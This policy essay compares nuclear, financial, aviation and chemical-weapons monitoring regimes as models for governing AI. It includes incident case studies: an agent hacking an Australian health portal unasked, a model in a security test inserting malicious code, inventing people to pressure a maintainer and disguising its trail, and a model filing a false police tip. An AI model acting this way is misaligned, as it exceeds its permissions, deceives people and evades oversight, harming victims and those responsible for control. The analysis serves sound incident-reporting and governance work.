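Stewart prefers the IAEA's advisory missions on physical protection to safeguards as a model. In these missions, foreign experts examine how well a country guards its nuclear material and plants. The service began in 1995, and 60 states had hosted 100 missions by 2023, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. The IAEA sends a mission only when a country asks for one, and it stresses that the missions are confidential.

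An AI version could start without a treaty or an agreed threshold. Experts could assess whether a country's regulator has enough skilled staff and how well developers protect their models from theft. The security checks would address the problem of copying, which a chip register can do little about. For these checks, the experts could use the five levels of security that RAND has defined for AI models. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

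Like other peer reviews, however, such missions are unlikely to expose a government that is breaking an agreement, and their confidential advice does little to reassure other countries. The nuclear missions have averaged fewer than four a year, which would be slow for a technology that changes within months. Such missions suit a government that wants to protect its models but does not know how, whereas safeguards are meant for cases where other countries doubt a government's word.

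## How would incident reporting and early warning work for AI?

A reporting system for AI could borrow reporting criteria and deadlines from the health regulations, the severity scale used for nuclear accidents, and the monitoring of shared suppliers used in finance. Three incidents in the summer of 2026 show how well these measures would work for AI. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal. Australia would have learned of the break-in four weeks sooner if OpenAI had been required to report it within 24 hours of noticing it. But OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay.

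Counting chips would have revealed none of the three incidents, because each began with a few runs among a great many, on computers the operators were entitled to use.

### What should count as a reportable incident?

Defining an AI incident as harm or a serious unintended action is not precise enough for a law. Most existing definitions start from harm.

| Definition | What it covers | Deadline for reporting | Would it cover the Australian break-in? |
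|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI incident" | Harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment; events that could plausibly lead to such harm are "hazards" | None | At least as a hazard |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | Doubtful, since nobody has found serious harm |
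| California, "critical safety incident" | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm; also a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| Australia, proposed | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, possibly with near misses | Not yet set | Yes |

The Australian proposal comes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written after the break-in. The review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026, but this created no duty to report and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber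 Risks* (2026) notes. Legislation is due in 2027.

A definition based on harm misses the incidents that are most useful as warnings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own in July, which its *Incident Report* describes as "unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Lawmakers could build on that phrase by defining a reportable incident as any event in which an AI system seriously harms someone, takes unsanctioned action against outsiders, or evades the people who are supposed to control it.

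The duty would also have to cover training and testing, because all three incidents happened during those stages. The Australian incident involved a model that OpenAI used only internally and that lacked the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). And the duty would have to apply to whoever runs the model, which in the British case was a government institute.

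### The Medicare break-in, step by step

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

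| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has a record of the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
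| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

A 24-hour reporting duty would have applied from 12 August at the latest, so Australia would have heard by 13 August, 28 days before the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The health regulations deal with this problem by requiring a prompt first notice, with the details to follow.

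It also matters who receives the notice. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, so almost 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. Under the nuclear accident convention, each country must name an office that answers at any hour. Australia could have named the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, which did not hear from Services Australia until 15 September.

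A notice in mid-August would have let the two agencies close the flaw, save the server's logs and check whether anyone else had got in the same way. They could also have warned the rest of the government, since the agent had reached four Australian government systems in all. The notice would have come too late to stop the agent, which had finished weeks before.

The government then added to the delay. PM&C's review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", but it also finds that Australian procedures were designed for malicious attacks and poorly suited to recognising something new. Staff treated the email as a tip about a software flaw, and it took nine days to reach the people responsible for assessing what it meant that an AI agent had found and used the flaw.

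OpenAI is not known to have had a record of the break-in until 54 of the 83 days before the email had passed. The break-in turned up in a review of what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records and search them promptly. A reporting duty alone would reward a company for not looking, because the reporting deadline would run only from when somebody noticed the incident.

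### Four questions for an AI incident

Under the health regulations, a government must report an event if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes. The table below adapts the questions to AI and applies them to the Australian case, the AISI test and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia. The wording of the adapted questions is hypothetical.

| Question | Medicare portal | AISI test | Philadelphia tip |
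|---|---|---|---|
| Did it do serious harm, or could it easily have done? | Unclear | Yes | Doubtful |
| Was the behaviour unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could it affect other countries? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Might a government restrict AI products because of it, or mistake it for a deliberate attack? | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Must other governments be told? | Yes | Yes | No |

OpenAI could have answered these questions on 12 August. The first answer was debatable, because OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. An American company's agent had broken into a foreign government's computers without anyone asking it to, so the answers to the second and third were yes. The fourth answer was also yes, because an agency that found the intruder in its logs might well have suspected a hostile state.

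The questions sort these three cases sensibly, but they would work less well across many cases. AI agents are new enough that much of what they do wrong is unexpected, and most of them work on the internet, where borders hardly matter. In health, few diseases are both strange and likely to cross a border. If the same false tip had gone to the police in Toronto, the third answer would have been yes, and the United States would have had to notify Canada about a message in a spam folder. An AI version would probably have to require a yes to the question about harm and to one other question.

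Anthropic owed the Philadelphia police, as the victim, a prompt warning whether or not other governments needed to be told. A good law would keep the duty to warn victims separate from the duty to notify other governments.

### How serious is a near miss?

AISI tested how well seven AI models could hack simulated computer networks, in a total of 122 runs with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents targeted real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

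On 28 July an alarm about data leaving through an anonymity network led AISI to the agent. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The Philadelphia case was much smaller and went unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks and carry them out on random web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system's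 notification went to spam, so no detective followed up the tip. Anthropic found the submission in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

A scale that measured only harm would put both cases at or near zero. The lower levels of the nuclear scale also depend on how many layers of protection failed, which suits AI better. In the AISI test, the network controls let the agent reach outsiders, nobody was watching the runs live, and the last protection was the maintainer's judgement. In Philadelphia, only a spam filter, which nobody had installed for this purpose, kept the tip from reaching a detective. By this measure, the false tip deserves a higher rating than it would get for its trivial effect alone.

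Someone still has to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. Suppose two assessors agree that the malicious code would have done $100 million of damage if the maintainer had accepted it, but one puts the chance of that at one in ten and the other at one in a thousand. Their expected losses are $10 million and $100,000, which are two levels apart on a scale with tenfold steps like the nuclear one, and neither assessor could prove the other wrong. In several cases, AISI describes the margin only as "narrow".

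One way around this is to publish two ratings, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that would have followed if one more protection had failed. Assessors would still have to estimate how severe that harm would have been, but not how likely it was. The second rating would be high for the AISI test and fairly low for Philadelphia, where the likely result was some wasted police work or, at worst, suspicion of an innocent person.

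Frequency is also hard to grade. AISI counted 19 actions, but most were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so filing 19 reports would exaggerate the frequency and filing one might understate it. The difference between models is clearer when counted by run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and in 1 of 35 runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21 per cent rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because some tasks were misconfigured in a way that gave an agent reason to think it could succeed only by going beyond the test, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

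AI companies that rated the severity of their own incidents would be tempted to rate them too low at first, as Japan did with Fukushima. AISI has announced that METR, the non-profit evaluator, will independently review its case. Outside ratings of companies' incidents would also be useful, even if they came weeks after the companies' own.

### A stability board for AI

Each incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. To look at the whole system as well, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2023. The board would be modelled on the FSB and deal directly with technology companies. National regulators and standard-setting bodies would use it to pool their knowledge and prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading.

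The comparison with the Financial Stability Board (FSB) is weakest on pooling information, which is the FSB's greatest strength. The FSB's members already had strong powers over banks, so they had a lot of information to share. Outside the EU, few authorities have such powers over AI developers, so a board founded today would consist largely of officials who read the same published reports. It could still do useful work on connections, because the companies that use AI hold much of the relevant information, and governments already regulate many of these companies.

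AI suppliers could be scored in much the same way as the FSB scores big banks. A supplier would get a high score if many others depended on it and could not easily replace it. The FSB has suggested indicators of this sort for finance, covering how critical a supplier's services are, how concentrated the market is and how easily customers could switch.

Suppose a country has 100 banks of equal importance. Supplier A's model runs critical services at 40 of them, and 30 of these could switch to another model within a day. Supplier B sells directly to 5 banks, but 20 more use its model through other companies' software. None of these 25 banks could switch in less than a month.

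| Way of counting | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customers | 40 | 5 |
| Direct and indirect users | 40 | 25 |
| Users that could not switch within a day | 10 | 25 |

A failure at B would do more lasting damage than one at A, even though a list of customers makes A look eight times as important. This result depends on whether the banks' answers about switching are accurate. The FSB notes that some technology companies now supply both AI models and the computers that run them. A bank that keeps a second model in reserve gains little if both models run in the same company's data centres, and the bank may not have checked whether they do.

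Regulators would mainly use suppliers' scores to decide where stricter rules apply. They might, for example, require customers of a high-scoring supplier to practise working without it once a year. Like a bank's score, a supplier's score would not show how likely the supplier was to fail.

The board could also hold regular exercises on tail risks, as the IMF and the FSB do for finance, though twice a year is probably not often enough for AI. In one exercise, researchers might discover that a popular model can be made to reveal its customers' data, and its developer might want to switch it off the same day. The participants would have to work out which hospitals and banks would stop functioning, who could ask for a delay, and whether the replacement has the same flaw. The board should also record what each participant agrees to fix and ask about it at the next exercise, which the IMF did not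 do systematically with its warnings.

| Tool | Who holds the data |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whoever ran the model; sometimes the victim, in its own logs |
| Severity ratings | The developer for what the model did, the victim for the damage |
| Supplier scores | Banks, hospitals and other users for their direct suppliers; software companies for the models underneath |
| Tail-risk exercises | Developers for what new models can do, security agencies for current attacks, regulators for weak points in their own sectors |

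No single body holds all of this information. For example, until Services Australia had searched its own records, the severity rating of the Medicare case would have depended on OpenAI's assurance that the agent took no personal data.

### Would companies report, and would it help?

An agent can break into a computer in minutes, while officials need days to read, check and pass on a warning. A reporting system is useless against an attack that spreads that fast, and only automatic barriers and constant monitoring by the operator will help. AISI contained its incident because it had an alarm on its own network. But a weakness may last much longer than the first attack, and a report can protect the next target if it arrives before the weakness is fixed. The flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open for almost three months after the agent found it, and anyone else could have used it during that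 time.

A harder problem is that companies will hide incidents if reporting brings punishment. Australia's plans include both protection for people who report and penalties for developers. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes one recommendation to protect developers and others who disclose incidents and near misses, and another to explore a criminal offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm by its model. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has promised a regulator with significant penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants company leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

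Aviation has handled a similar conflict since 1976. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Australia has a comparable system for companies that pay a ransom to hackers. They must report the payment, but the government may use the report only for certain purposes, and it is generally not admissible in court against the company.

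Under the same approach, a regulator could punish an AI company for carelessness proved by other evidence, but could not use the company's own report against it. A company that failed to report would face a heavier penalty than one that did. This would work less well than it does for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, so leaving the name off a report protects the person who wrote it, but anyone in the industry could guess which of a handful of AI developers had trained the model in question. Anonymity would be more useful to employees who report something their company has not. Victims may also see this protection as impunity, and the Philadelphia police, who publicly called Anthropic's delay "unacceptable", might not have been satisfied with a confidential report to someone else.

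Critics also predict that regulators would receive too many reports. If one run in a million looked suspicious, a review of a billion runs would produce 1,000 cases, and a regulator with ten analysts would fall behind at once. False alarms wear out readers of financial warnings in the same way. The answer is probably to report within 24 hours only the few cases that pass a test like the four questions, and to collect the rest in a monthly table. One agent filling in a form it should have left alone means little, but a rise in the table from 5 such cases a month to 50 would suggest a change in how developers train their models.

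Finally, a report that explains how an agent got in can help others do the same. Software companies have long handled this by telling the owner of a flawed system first and publishing only after the flaw is fixed. Similarly, before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. An international system would need a secure channel for such reports. OpenAI sent its description of the Medicare flaw by ordinary email to a public tip line, five days before the agency confirmed the flaw. The warning to other countries could at first leave out the technique and name only the software that needs checking.

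## Why would states and companies let a monitor in?

Governments and companies have mostly accepted monitors for one of four reasons. They got technology in return, they would have lost business by refusing, the monitor examined their regulator without seeing their secrets, or the monitor visited their sites under rules that protected those secrets. Each of these reasons could persuade many countries to accept monitoring of AI. The United States and China will be the hardest to persuade, because they depend least on anyone else's models or approval.

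### Technology in exchange for inspections

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, mainly as a way to share civilian nuclear technology. Countries that wanted American reactors and fuel had to accept checks on them. The NPT later generalized this bargain, promising access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards.

The exchange has worked even with India, which never joined the treaty. Most suppliers cut India off after it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity because India was short of uranium. That September the main supplier countries agreed to trade with it again. In return, India promised to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, some of them still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. With imported fuel, its reactors were running at about 80 per cent of capacity by 2012.

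India's nuclear deal covered 14 reactors, but older supply contracts already required safeguards at six of them, so the deal added only eight. India kept another eight reactors closed to inspectors, and critics pointed out that imported fuel would free its own uranium for weapons.

For AI, the offer could be chips, computing time or access to the best models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests that sharing frontier AI might draw countries into a system of rules, though it calls the idea speculative. Much would depend on what the supplier shares. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer throws the inspectors out. A country that has received a model's parameters, however, can keep using them even if it does the same. Access to a model in the supplier's own data centre gives the supplier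 more leverage, because it can switch off access within minutes. None of this will tempt a country that trains its own frontier models, and good open-weight models make the offer less attractive to everyone else.

### Market pressure from a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). It cannot fine anyone, but it publishes the names of countries that fall short. Countries on its "grey list" have promised to fix serious weaknesses within an agreed time, as FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains. Its black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Burma.

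The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026, Monaco had substantially completed its plan of reforms, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and the FATF removed it two weeks later. The FATF kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about its slow progress, according to *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

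The pressure on listed countries comes from banks. The US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks to consider the FATF's position on these countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A New York bank that handles payments for a bank in a listed country must do more checks and faces a greater risk of penalties, so it may stop handling them.

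*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of its quarterly national income. Inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after the country leaves the list, probably because banks are slower to rebuild relationships than to end them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) also found a large drop in inflows. Earlier studies disagreed, and one that covered 38 tax havens found little systematic effect. Banks often react while the FATF is still evaluating a country, so the effect of the listing itself is hard to isolate.

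These studies measured flows of money, and Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering. Other researchers they cite think listing can trap poorer countries in superficial compliance. The losses are largest in developing countries and in economies that trade a lot. Listing therefore puts the most pressure on countries that need foreign banks and little on those already cut off.

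A similar list for AI would name countries that supervise their developers badly. Someone would need to act on it, as banks act on the FATF's list. Chip makers and cloud companies are the obvious candidates, since developers cannot train frontier models without them. But most of these companies are American, and they could hardly use a list against the United States.

### Audits of national regulators

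Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited the national authorities that inspect airlines, rather than the airlines themselves. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines and fixing any faults found. The results matter abroad because a country can refuse to recognise another's licences if they fall short of the minimum international standards.

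In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator was not licensing airlines properly. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that spring, before ICAO published the finding. By the end of the year Thailand had replaced the regulator with a new authority, which re-examined each airline and stopped several from flying abroad until they passed. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The United States, which makes its own assessments, did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

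The audit changed how Thailand regulated its airlines. It is harder to establish whether it prevented accidents, because one country has too few crashes over a few years to compare. A good audit result can also be misleading. The United States scored well in ICAO's audits, but its regulator had let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

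Auditing regulators suits AI partly because the auditors need not see a model or a data centre. It would also be cheap, since only a few countries have frontier developers. But AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do, so the weakness that Boeing exposed would probably be worse for AI.

### Inspections that protect secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has typically carried out about 240 of these inspections a year.

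A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspected country may then use managed access, which lets it cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers and make inspectors choose rooms at random. It must still make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question in some other way. The OPCW's analysers can also run in a restricted mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so inspectors can check for a nerve agent without learning the recipe for a company's new pesticide.

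The American chemical industry helped work out these rules and then lobbied for the treaty, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. But American drug makers opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the same decade. The protection of secrets explains part of the difference. The chemical treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, and the chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

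Such protection can go too far. In its law to apply the treaty, the United States banned inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how effective managed access would be against a government with something to hide.

An AI inspector could follow the same principle by running agreed tests on the company's own computers and taking away only the results. The company would keep the model's parameters and training methods to itself. The two sides would still have to agree on tests that reveal enough, and nobody has a list of dangerous abilities as definite as a list of nerve agents.

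### Four designs for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and co-authors (2023), proposes combining audits like those in aviation with market pressure. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators meet minimum standards, and those regulators would inspect companies. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

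The more of a developer's profit comes from certified countries, the more reason it has to meet the standards. Suppose a developer makes $3 billion a year in profit, and meeting the standards would cost it $500 million. If certified countries provide a tenth of the profit, losing them would cost $300 million, so the developer would rather stay out. If they provide a quarter, it would lose $750 million, so it has good reason to press its government to seek certification. The plan therefore needs a few large markets to join early. It also leaves out military AI, which governments are least willing to show anyone.

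Ho and colleagues, who include Trager, describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They are cautious about monitoring, which they think would be "highly difficult" between rival great powers. They also see problems in giving countries a reason to join, keeping standards up to date and limiting the organisation's scope. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models the organisation would cover.

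The most far-reaching option is an agency with its own inspectors. In spring 2023 the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Such an agency could check a government's claims directly, which a certifier of regulators cannot do. But states and companies would have to consent to far more, because the agency's staff would need to enter laboratories and data centres.

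*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, predicts a network of overlapping bodies rather than a single agency. Climate change is governed this way, with separate organisations handling treaties, science and funding. Such a network can start without a treaty, make progress on several subjects at once, and let a small group of countries move ahead. But it can leave gaps, and a government that dislikes one body's rules can turn to another. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can fragment such a system. AI already has a network of this kind, with two scientific panels, several testing institutes and the EU's regulator.

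The payment column below follows the practice of similar existing bodies.

| Design | Who faces inspection | Who would probably pay | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | National regulators | Member states, as for ICAO | Loss of the certificate, then trade restrictions |
| Governance organisation | Countries, and perhaps companies | Member states | Help with meeting the standards; penalties undecided |
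| Agency with inspectors | Developers, data centres and their governments | Member states, with richer ones paying more, as for the IAEA | A report to a board of governments, which may seek sanctions |
| Network of bodies | Depends on the body | Each body's own members | Anything from advice to exclusion from a market |

Whoever pays for the monitor gains influence over it. The United States provides about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, so a US threat to withhold payment is serious. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a country that owns such weapons pays for checks on their destruction, while all members share the cost of industrial inspections. An AI agency could instead charge chip owners an annual fee. At $25 per chip, the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would raise about $500 million a year, close to the IAEA's regular budget. Owners would barely notice the fee,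 since each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

### How long institutions take to build

| Body | Started work | Important later power | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 1947 | Compulsory audits, 1999 | 52 |
| IAEA | 1957 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 40 |
| FATF | 1989 | First public list of uncooperative countries, 2000 | 11 |
| OPCW | 1997 | Had inspectors from the start | 0, after about 17 years of talks |
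| FSB | 2009 | First list of systemically important banks, 2011 | 2 |

The IAEA published its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after its founding, and the safeguards at first covered only small reactors. The Soviet Union opposed safeguards until about 1963. Once it and the United States both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, they could agree on the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968. After Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, governments took six years to approve the Additional Protocol.

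Governments set up the Financial Stability Board less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed. They could move quickly because they were enlarging an existing forum, needed no treaty and gave it no power over anyone. The chemical weapons inspectorate had strong powers from its first day, but only because governments had spent a long time negotiating them.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants an international framework for managing AI risks within a year, beginning with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That might be enough time to set up a body like the Financial Stability Board, but past negotiations suggest it is far too little to agree on inspectors with a right of entry.

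Even an existing body may work too slowly. The FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. If AI regulators were audited on that schedule, developers might release several generations of models before auditors returned to a country whose regulator had passed.

Governments could save time by training inspectors and testing equipment before they agree on a treaty. The IAEA's first team reached Iraq within about six weeks of the 1991 ceasefire terms, largely because the agency already had experienced staff. An AI agency that began recruiting only after its treaty took effect would lose a year or more.

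### The positions of 2026

According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the framework needs "credible and independent oversight". He said aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because governments held their makers to account. The day before, at a summit in Barbados, he had asked governments to start talks (allAfrica, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, and the Council still had not agreed on a successor in early December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). His deadline may therefore lose its main supporter before talks begin.

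Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, was one of the eight candidates for UN Secretary-General in September. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she called for governments to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons and said an agreement between the United States and China was essential. She presents her friendship with President Trump as an advantage.

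Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, also think existing institutions are a good guide. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has already governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that first called for an international AI safety body in May 2023 (*Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*).

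Others want to stop some AI development. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous research and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Any country could impose the market ban alone, and the ban would put the same kind of pressure on companies as Trager's plan would put on countries.

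Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, doubts that a comprehensive ban could work. He told Lenta.ru in October that verifying one is technically almost impossible, because the most advanced work is secret, the technology has both civilian and military uses, and vast numbers of people use it. He therefore thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. His objection is strong against a general ban on AI but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need tens of thousands of chips, though inspectors still have no reliable way to find hidden data centres. A ban needs good verification even more than milder rules do, because a single country that cheated could gain a large lead over those that obeyed.

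Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed milder rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). American law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules for its own benefit.

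Sacks has reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic would find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would. But the waiting period would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The details of a law, such as which companies it exempts, are a better test of whom it favours than the motives of the people who propose it.

At the UN in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, Aguirre reports. In its account of the November talks between Trump and President Xi, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement,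 according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Neither side promised to let anyone check that humans stay in control. But the Soviet Union rejected nuclear safeguards for years before it supported them, so a refusal in 2026 need not be permanent.

### The case against a strong central monitor

An agency that could enter any AI laboratory and stop any training run would let whoever controlled it decide which countries got advanced AI. The IAEA limits a similar danger by leaving its Board to judge compliance and the Security Council to impose binding sanctions, though this division has often delayed or prevented action. An AI agency that could order an immediate halt would act faster, but a mistaken or politically motivated order would do harm before anyone could appeal.

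Governments also have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In the 1990s a UN commission searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons. Reports in early 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. The reports badly damaged the commission, and the Security Council replaced it that December. China would expect an AI agency with American staff to spy on it, and the United States would fear the same of Chinese inspectors.

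A central agency would also be an attractive target for thieves. Suppose each of five companies has a one in twenty chance of losing its secrets in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five lose them in the same year is about one in three million. If an agency keeps copies of all five companies' secrets and is just as easy to break into, that chance rises to more than one in twenty. The agency could avoid most of this added risk by leaving the material with the companies and having its inspectors examine it there, as managed access allows.

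Strict rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. If inspections cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while a start-up with $100 million would pay 20 per cent. Exempting small developers would help, but they may become able to build dangerous models as training methods improve. Fees that rise with the number of chips would spread the cost more fairly.

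Many governments still resent the NPT for letting five states keep their nuclear weapons. Countries without frontier AI developers have a similar complaint about limits on training, since a limit that took effect today would leave the United States and China with the strongest models. Other countries would probably want guaranteed access to those models before they accepted a limit.
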